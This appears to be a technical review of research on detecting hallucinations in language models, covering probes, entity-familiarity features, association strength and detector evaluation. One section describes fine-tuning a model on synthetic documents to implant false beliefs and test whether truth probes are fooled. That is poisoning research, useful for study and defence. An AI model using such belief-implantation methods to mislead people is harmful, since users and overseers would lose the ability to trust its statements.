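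Ni and colleagues' finding that co-occurrence predicts correct answers doesn't contradict these results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with strong associations, getting 80 right, and 100 with weak associations, getting 30 right. It gives all the strongly associated answers the same high confidence, so a detector's AUROC within that group is 0.5. Among the weakly associated answers, confidence is lower but more informative, with an AUROC of 0.8. The 110 right and 90 wrong answers make 9,900 pairs, and the overall AUROC is

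(80 × 20 × 0.5 + 30 × 70 × 0.8 + 80 × 70 × 1 + 30 × 20 × 0) / 9,900 = 0.82

Most of this score comes from pairs that compare a strongly associated right answer with a weakly associated wrong one. Confidence is useless for finding the 20 errors among the strongly associated answers, but the score doesn't reflect this.

Ni and colleagues counted only the particular film, song or player in the question. The SimpleQA test also counts general terms from the question, such as "computer scientist", which appear alongside many wrong answers.

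### Making a falsehood frequent

The invented biographies contain no false statements. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when truth and falsehood are equally frequent. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one incorrect solution. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the incorrect ones that the program could have generated:

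share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(incorrect)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer a share of 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer in either case. The modest preference for correct answers therefore seems to depend on the errors being irregular. However, the correct answer's share was 55.6% under a different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results.

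Comparing each correct solution with only one incorrect solution would have greatly exaggerated the preference for correct solutions. In the test with random errors, the correct solution won 87.4% of such comparisons. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among 12 possible errors, each error gets only about 4%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the errors together are just as probable. Tests of detectors that pair each true answer with a single false one can mislead in the same way.

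*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the "truth" models encode in their activations is consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If so, adding enough documents that assert a falsehood should make a probe classify it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had another model write documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, along with as many ordinary web pages.

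Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on true and false statements about general knowledge. They counted an implantation as successful if the probe classified the implanted false statement as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and trained new probes to tell true from false. They tested each probe on a topic that was missing from its training examples.

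| Type of false claim | Example | Standard probe | Probe trained on implanted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | usually classified it as true | missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour | usually classified it as true | missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually classified it as true | detected them |
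| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often failed to classify it as true | detected them |

Repetition alone therefore did not make every falsehood look true. Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents was enough to implant most claims, but obvious errors needed more. The probability that the original model gave to a claim was a good predictor of how well training implanted it, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. Making the sources in the documents look more or less credible had little effect.

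The results with the standard probe don't show that frequency is necessary either. Slocum and colleagues got similar results on many claims by asserting them in the model's instructions, without further training. When challenged, though, the instructed models often abandoned the claims, while the fine-tuned models mostly defended them. So a standard truth probe can respond to what the current context asserts as well as to what the model has learned.

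The stricter probes often separated true from false claims even though the model had learned both from synthetic documents, which suggests that the probes used something other than frequency, though possibly not truth. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes and found that it drew partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on this.

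It is also hard to say whether a probe has failed when it classifies an implanted falsehood as true. For someone who wants to detect false statements, it has missed one. But if the training changed what the model believes, the probe may have identified that belief correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implanted belief has taken hold requires the same methods as checking any other belief of a model. Slocum and colleagues did not test token probability or semantic entropy.

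More training on ordinary text doesn't reliably teach a model to separate what is true from what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of true claims that sound true and false claims that sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than a Mercury year. Their performance rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

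### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones people use, and training text that is almost entirely uniform. Each invented person's biography covers the same six attributes, the researchers choose a few simple associations, and the biographies contain no mistakes. Real text has many overlapping associations of unknown strength. Results don't always carry over even between small models. Miao and Kearns found that late repetition helped T5 but harmed GPT-2.

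One way to check the main finding is to ask ordinary models about invented people and things. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, put 3,000 such questions to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the chief executive of a company, and the right response was always to decline to answer. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five subjects, so nearly all of them should have been equally unfamiliar to the models.

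The models still made up answers for some relations much more often than for others. Lu and colleagues tested whether this depended on how simple each relation is inside the model. Using real examples, they fitted one formula per relation to the model's internal representations:

answer ≈ W × subject + b

The formula's fit was then measured by how much closer it brought the subject's representation to the right answer's on held-out examples. Models made up answers more often for relations that the formula fitted well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. In one model, the relation between landmarks and countries had a fit score of 0.94, and the model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. The relation between companies and their chief executives scored only 0.62.

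These results agree with the surname experiment in that errors varied a great deal among equally rare subjects, so the subject's rarity can't explain the differences. The same kind of structure was associated with higher accuracy when the models answered questions about real subjects. However, Lu and colleagues measured whether models answered or refused, not how confident they were, and the evidence is a correlation across 15 relations. Some relations may also be more common in training text, or have a few popular answers that are easy to guess. Lu and colleagues controlled for several features of the possible answers, but could not measure how often the models had seen each relation.

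## Inside the model: signals of recall and signals of truth

A language model can use a surname to guess the birthplace of someone it has no information about. Researchers have traced how a name in a question leads to an answer inside the model. Their work is relevant to what a probe can detect, because activations might indicate that the model is recalling something about the subject without indicating that the answer is true.

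### How a model recalls a fact

Inside a language model, each token has a long list of numbers, its representation, which the model updates layer by layer. Every layer adds two terms:

new representation = old representation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately and can add associations stored in its weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into probabilities for the next token.

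In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which it completed correctly, and found three steps. In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes associated with the subject, here Beats Music, to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation, here ownership, then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the subject's representation. They observed this last step in about 70% of predictions.

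To find these routes, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. This order suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

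Geva and colleagues also converted the subject's representation into words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This overlap is evidence that the words are associated with the subject, but not that they are true of it. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the final step picked "Thailand" or "Bangkok", the model would produce a false answer by the same process as a true one. Geva and colleagues did not test this because they studied only correct answers.

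The route may also depend on the subject's popularity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons that control access to a model's stored facts about a particular entity. Not every entity has such a neuron, and popular entities are more likely to have one.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

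representation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Here each d is a direction and each a is its strength, which is usually zero. Ferrando and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then looked for directions that were active on many known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse.

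The best directions worked for all four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma model (2 billion parameters), the unknown-entity direction was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity direction was active on the real versions.

These directions also affect behaviour. Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction to the representation of a name made the chat version of the model refuse almost every question in a set about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the direction also reduced attention to the entity in later layers, which interfered with the last step of recall.

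The labels in this experiment depend on what the model got right, not on training frequency, which suggests that the directions track knowledge. They could still track rarity, because most unknown entities are presumably rare and the experiment had no separate group of rare entities that the model had learned. The directions also describe the entity rather than the claim, so a false answer about a familiar person would still come with a signal that the model recognises the name.

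In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the internal features behind the replies of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for being unable to answer are active by default when the model acts as an assistant, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, the model made up a sport.

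When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the same model named a famous one he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model refuse. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall any of his papers. This is one example, and the explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be very strong, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

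Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a direction that predicts errors in general, using questions that a chat model did not refuse to answer. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information. They measured it before the model started its answer, so the score depends only on the question.

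### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested directly whether internal signals follow recall or truth. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which could lead a model to say correctly that he once lived there or falsely that he was born there.

They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people, asking for each person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these four relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess from a name. To find out how far an answer depended on the subject, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the model's output distribution before (P) and after (Q). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

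JS = H( (P + Q)/2 ) − ( H(P) + H(Q) )/2

where H is the entropy. It is 0 if blocking the subject changes nothing and 0.69 if the two distributions have no answers in common. Cheang and colleagues took the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and those below it unassociated hallucinations.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers tested how well several signals separated each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

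| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's representation | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last token's representation | 0.93 | 0.69 |

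The pattern was similar for Mistral. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.89 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.46 on associated ones, and the last-token probe had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63, respectively.

Page views did as well as answer probability without using any information from the model. Ni and colleagues had found that token probability clearly outperformed the subject's popularity on films, songs and basketball players. Popularity was an unusually strong guide to accuracy in this test, where LLaMA correctly answered 5% of questions in the group with the least popular subjects and 52% in the group with the most popular. A detector could therefore score 0.86 on this test by tracking rarity alone, although equal AUROCs don't show that the two signals flag the same answers.

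A single overall score would hide the weakness on associated hallucinations. They make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, so over all errors in their natural proportions answer probability would have an AUROC of

0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.49 = 0.80

and page views would have 0.81.

Other measurements fit the idea that correct answers and associated hallucinations come from the same process. In LLaMA's middle layers, the subject's representation was about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated ones. By layer 25, the last token's representations had become very different across questions for correct answers and associated hallucinations, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means pointing in the same direction). They remained more alike for unassociated hallucinations, at about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues suggest that little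 information about the subject reached the last token in unassociated hallucinations, so its representation mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared.

They also tried to teach LLaMA to refuse. In one version, they fine-tuned it to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. But it was no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations (28%) than questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

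After training on 1,000 associated hallucinations instead, the model refused only 33% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. The training consisted of one pass through the examples with small additions to the weights, so the result doesn't show how much a longer run could achieve.

### How much comes from the sorting

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is truthful. But the way they sort errors would produce some of this pattern by itself.

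The divergence depends partly on the model's confidence. If blocking attention to the subject lowers one name's probability from 90% to 1%, and the other names keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.50. If the probability falls from 10% to 1%, the divergence is only 0.02. Confident errors will therefore tend to count as associated and unconfident ones as unassociated, which helps explain why answer probability detects unassociated errors but misses associated ones.

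The threshold adds to the problem because it applies only to wrong answers. Suppose a detector measures only dependence on the subject, and this dependence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC would be 0.50, no better than chance. If the wrong answers were split at 0.5, the average for correct answers, and each group were compared with all the correct answers, the same detector would score 0.75 on the errors below the threshold and 0.25 on those above it. The split alone would create this gap, even if the model produced both kinds of error in the same way.

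The real signals are better than this hypothetical one, since answer probability would still have an AUROC of about 0.80 over all errors. But some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.49 comes from the sorting, which may also be why Mistral's 0.46 is below chance. Applying the threshold to correct answers too would make the comparison fairer, because the right and wrong answers would then depend equally on the subject.

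Cheang and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They accept that blocking attention was bound to strongly affect associated hallucinations, because they used the same intervention to define those hallucinations. As independent evidence, they corrupted the representations of the subject and of the last token. Both interventions strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, and had less effect on unassociated hallucinations.

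This evidence is only partly independent. The researchers again measured how far the output distribution moved, and a flat distribution tends to have less room to move whichever part of the model they disturb. The results on the size of the subject's representation and on repeated sampling are more helpful, because neither uses the sorting intervention or measures a shift in the output. They show that the two groups differ in other ways, though both results could still follow from selecting confident answers.

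Page views separated correct answers from associated hallucinations with an AUROC of only 0.48, so the two groups concerned about equally popular subjects and the test came close to holding popularity fixed. The test also selected the errors that depended most on the subject. The drop in performance could come from either the matched popularity or this selection. A better test of rarity would compare all right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects, without sorting the errors first.

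Most errors in such a test might be unassociated. Of LLaMA's answers about the most popular subjects, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial share of the errors people see, because people mostly ask about popular subjects. Their data partly support this. The associated share of errors rose from about 1% for the least popular subjects to 29% for the most popular, which is still well short of half.

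The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 also counts against the strongest version of their conclusion. If activations contained information only about recall, and recall were the same for correct answers and associated hallucinations, the score should be 0.50. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe detected 60% of the associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of the correct answers, which is better than chance but too inaccurate for practical use.

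The extra signal may reflect the type of question rather than truth. The last token's representation contains information about the relation, and a model may be right more often about dates of birth than about mothers, so a probe could do better than chance by recognising which relation the question asks about. A question-only baseline, tested on the same associated hallucinations, would show how much of the 0.69 this explains.

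### Controls for likely text

The main evidence for a separate truth signal comes from an older line of work, in which models read statements that researchers wrote for them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each one. Their simplest probe takes the average representation of the true statements, subtracts the average of the false ones, and uses the result as a direction:

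θ = average(true) − average(false)

The further a new statement lies along θ, the more likely the probe considers it to be true.

True statements are often also more probable text, so a probe that appears to detect truth might detect only probability. Marks and Tegmark separated the two by adding "not" to statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log-probability of the text was 0.85 for ordinary statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

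They also trained probes on text with no factual content, half of it ending in a likely token and half in an unlikely one. These probes worked on some sets of true and false statements, but did worse than chance on sets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, by contrast, classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models. Rarity would not easily explain this transfer, because whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four has little to do with how often a Spanish word appears in print.

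Negation also helps to rule out association. A probe trained only on positive statements about cities could learn that "Beijing" and "China" belong together. Marks and Tegmark propose that smaller models represent such a feature, which they call close association, alongside truth. Training on statements together with their opposites improved performance on other topics, which is the expected result if the opposites prevent the probe from using association. A detector that relied on close association would miss the errors that Cheang and colleagues call associated hallucinations.

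In another experiment, Marks and Tegmark moved the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and checked whether the model then called the statements true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85, but a direction from merely likely text also reached 0.70. The test sentences were ordinary Spanish translations, for which truth and probability almost coincide, so this experiment separates the two less clearly than the probe results do.

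They used simple statements that the models were very likely to know, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Their statements therefore provide little evidence about rare truths or common falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues later implanted falsehoods through training and found that a truth probe classified them as true, which also suggests that such probes follow what the model has learned.

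### Probes on the model's own answers

Judging a supplied statement is different from judging an answer that the model is producing. Orgad and colleagues studied the second case and, according to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens, from which a probe can also predict the type of error. The 0.69 above comes from a probe that reads the last token, which Cheang and colleagues define as the end of the prompt, so it works before the model has written any of the answer. A probe that reads the answer itself might find more information about truthfulness.

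The signal may not be useful across many kinds of question. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) report in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that Orgad and colleagues found it added little, on new datasets, to a baseline built on the model's output scores. For a stricter comparison, Li and colleagues combined the question's wording, the answer's text, the model's probabilities and the agreement between samples into one predictor of errors, then measured what activations added to it.

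In one of their tasks, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to give the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness. A response counted as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. Activations raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, because the catalogue number alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. The same numbers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake.

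On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding activations to the predictor raised its score by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the predictor also included the model's full response. Activations therefore contain some information that the other signals lack, but much of a probe's high score can come from information that is also in the question and the output, including any hint that the topic is obscure.

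Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) make the best case for using probes in practice in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long, detailed responses and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check the names, dates, citations and other details. They then trained linear probes to flag unsupported details as the model writes. The training gave most weight to the token in each detail that the probe scored as most suspect, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong.

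The table compares these probes with the best of three uncertainty scores: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. The figures are AUROCs.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, best uncertainty score | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Long medical responses | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
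| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

On long responses, the probes clearly outperformed the uncertainty scores, including on medical questions they had not been trained on. This may be because supervised probes can learn which parts of a text usually contain errors. On short answers and mathematics, the larger model's probe again beat the best uncertainty score, but the smaller model's probe did slightly worse than that score.

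The result on mathematics is relevant to rarity because the probes were trained on names and dates, and mistakes in algebra don't come from obscure people or places. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes found a broader signal of correctness. But a signal of difficulty or doubt would also transfer to mathematics, and semantic entropy's strong result with the smaller model shows that doubt alone can detect these errors fairly well. Solution length could also have contributed. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions had more chances to produce a high score. If longer solutions were also wrong more often, length would have helped the probes, as it did the baseline in Agnimo and colleagues' study.

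The labels may favour detectors that track rarity. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if the web search returned too little information to decide, which is more likely to happen with a true detail about an obscure subject than with one about a famous subject. The labelling system also made ordinary mistakes. When the researchers inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

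Probes also worked on text their own model hadn't written, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own text. So the signal can't depend entirely on what happened inside the model that made the error. Every probe did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't identify them as true. The probe's errors would then be false alarms caused by gaps in the smaller model's knowledge.

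Obeso and colleagues designed their probes to find invented details. They point out that a false claim can consist entirely of real details, so the probes are weak at detecting wrong relations between real people, places or events. Many associated hallucinations would be of this kind. An improved probe, which also adjusts the model's weights, caught about 70% of the hallucinated details at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a test where the model stopped as soon as a probe raised an alarm, meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

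### Familiarity and the stability of beliefs

If familiarity and truth are separate inside a model, changing what counts as true among unfamiliar statements should have little effect on how it represents familiar truths. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this in 21 open models, using two kinds of statement with no real-world truth value. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", probably appear in training text. Synthetic statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", contain invented names and should be new to the models.

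In the behavioural test, models saw 100 statements of one kind, followed by a true statement, and had to say whether the true statement was correct. The test measured the share of true statements that a model had accepted before seeing the 100 statements but no longer accepted afterwards. For statements about cities, the median share was 51% to 53% after synthetic statements and 17% to 27% after fictional ones. For definitions of words, it was 49% to 67% after synthetic statements and 29% to 34% after fictional ones. The true statements that models stopped accepting often involved rare or obscure concepts, a pattern found in 15 of the 21 models.

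Familiarity had a large effect on what the models said but hardly any on how linear probes of their internal representations classified true statements. Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true. The retrained probe rejected fewer than 2% of the city statements that the original had accepted, and fewer than 8% of the definitions.

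This is weaker evidence for a truth signal than it appears. Real truths were labelled "true" in every version of the training data, so retraining did little to push the probe towards rejecting them, whatever feature it used. The behavioural result also has a simpler explanation, which is that a hundred nonsense statements may make a model misinterpret the question.

The study also varies the familiarity of the surrounding statements, not of the claim under test, and it does not measure how well any detector finds errors. To check that the synthetic statements were less familiar, Dies and colleagues used the models' token probabilities as a stand-in for exposure during training. A test of whether uncertainty reflects anything besides exposure can't assume that token probabilities measure exposure.

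## Wrong answers about subjects the model knows well

Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the theoretical physicist Edward Witten has not. A model can answer a question about each man correctly and still choose Einstein when asked which of the two fits a description that excludes winners of the prize. Neither missing knowledge nor an obscure subject would explain this error.

Researchers look for these errors by asking the model for the needed facts in isolation, then setting a task that requires it to use them. If the model gives the facts correctly but fails the task, it had access to the facts when it made the error. A detector that responds only to ignorance should miss such an error, while a detector of falsehood should flag it. The associated hallucinations discussed earlier don't show that the model had the facts, because Cheang and colleagues sorted them by how much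 the answer depended on the subject, and the model may never have learned the right answer.

### Two checks and a choice

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test of this kind called Scientist QA. They started with the profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and selected the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a paragraph that roughly fits both scientists but includes a decisive fact that rules one of them out. The model being tested is given the two names and the paragraph, without web access, and has to choose which scientist the paragraph describes. In separate conversations, it answers a yes-or-no question about the decisive fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the physics prize and whether Witten did.

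The test has 2,925 questions. The table gives the results for all eight model settings. The last two columns are shares of each setting's errors.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Questions with both checks passed | Errors with both checks passed | Errors with both checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 76.34% | 60.66% | 1.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 86.26% | 36.26% | 4.95% |
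| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, no reasoning | 37.23% | 59.52% | 55.10% | 1.93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 79.28% | 45.31% | 5.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 97.13% | 78.08% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 97.74% | 80.43% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 85.54% | 57.56% | 3.49% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 87.04% | 53.00% | 2.67% |

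Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking made 699 errors. It had passed both checks in 424 of those cases and failed both in 9. Cases with both checks failed made up at most 5.50% of errors in any setting.

But that maximum understates the role of ignorance. The right answers to the two checks are always opposite, so a model that passes exactly one has given the same reply about both scientists. Its replies therefore provide no basis for choosing between them. Such cases make up 38% of Claude's errors at low thinking and 59% at high thinking. The error rate also depended heavily on knowledge. GPT-5.2 at high thinking chose wrongly on 6.25% of questions after passing both checks and on 37.20% of the rest.

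Lucky guesses can't explain many of the double passes. Blind guessing would produce double failures as often as double passes, but Claude at low thinking had 25 double failures and 2,233 double passes. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, error rates fell to at most 3.38%, and to zero in six of the eight settings. The models could therefore compare two profiles well, but had difficulty recalling and applying the decisive fact when they had only the names.

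These errors do not seem to come from a preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.30% of questions, but the error rate was lower on these questions than on the others in all eight settings. For Claude at low thinking, it was 17.40% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.19% when they were not. Errors were also less common in every setting when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1% for fame. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the error rate was 5.11% on these questions and 10.87% on the rest.

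One likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. When a model passed only one check, it chose wrongly more often if it had missed the fact about the wrong scientist than the fact about the right one. Fame therefore doesn't seem to cause these errors, but they are more common with less famous scientists, so a detector that tracks rarity might have some success on the full test. The fame figures combine all the questions, so they don't show whether obscurity still matters once a model has passed both checks.

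Hu and colleagues suggest that particular associations, such as a link between a person and an award, override the decisive fact. They could not measure how often those links occur in the models' training text because it is secret.

A second test uses everyday choices instead of biography. In the example that motivates it, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 such choices, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek Chat. Obscurity can't explain errors about car washes and lawnmowers. But the researchers designed each scenario around a tempting shortcut, so these rates are poor evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

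### How training frequency strengthens an association

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested whether training frequency gives an association this kind of power. They treat the choice between two answers as a competition between two associations, which they call keys:

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ [P(right key) / P(wrong key)] × [P(question | right key) / P(question | wrong key)]

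The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in training, and the second compares how strongly each is linked to the question's wording. If the wrong association was four times as common and the right one is only twice as strongly linked to the wording, the odds are two to one for the wrong answer, other things being equal. The formula assumes that the model's associations reflect frequencies in its training text, and that the model answers correctly whenever the right association is stronger.

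To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three small models on sentences about them. Every person appeared in 40 sentences, so all were equally rare. For one person in each pair, one institution appeared in 2 of the 40 sentences in every run, while a second appeared in 2 to 28, depending on the run. For the other person, the two institutions swapped roles.

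The test prompt then contained biographies of both people and a question about which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help identify the right person. Tong and colleagues measured how much more the model preferred the wrong person when it had mostly seen this institution with the wrong person than when it had mostly seen it with the right person.

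The effect, measured as a difference in average log-probability per token, was close to zero with equal exposure. At the largest imbalance (28 sentences against 2), it was 0.232 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.064 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.564 for Ministral 3 3B. The probability of the wrong name relative to the right one rose by a factor of 1.76 per token for Ministral, but only 1.07 for Llama. The effect grew with exposure for every model and random seed.

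The strength of an association can therefore change a model's preference even when the people are equally rare, which agrees with the earlier experiments on surnames and birthplaces. But the experiment measured preferences, which can shift without changing the answer.

Tong and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on real Scientist QA questions. They blanked out keywords by replacing their internal representations with an average one. Single keywords had large effects on both right and wrong answers, so a strong association is not in itself a sign of error. Keyword pairs had opposing effects more often in wrong answers (19.3%) than in right ones (13.7%).

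A follow-up covered 91 wrong answers with such a conflict, with ten new answers sampled for each question. Blanking the keyword that favoured the wrong scientist raised the share of correct answers from 37.9% to 52.4%, while blanking an unrelated phrase of the same length gave 38.0%.

The model did not repeat these errors consistently, since the starting figure of 37.9% means it named the right scientist more than a third of the time when asked again. The conflicting keywords may make these errors less stable than others, but they show that a model can be unsure of a wrong answer even when it knows the right one.

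### A detector that alters the question

Tong and colleagues turned this idea into a detector. It needs the model's answer and a rival answer, which in Scientist QA is simply the other name. The detector first calculates how strongly the model prefers its own answer:

m = average log-probability of the chosen answer − average log-probability of the rival

It then blanks out each two-word phrase in the question and records the change in m. Next it deletes the phrase with the largest effect and repeats the process on the shortened question. If the original answer was wrong, deleting a misleading phrase may let the right association determine the answer. If it was right, deleting the key evidence tends to leave the two answers nearly tied. A classifier trained on labelled answers learns to distinguish these patterns.

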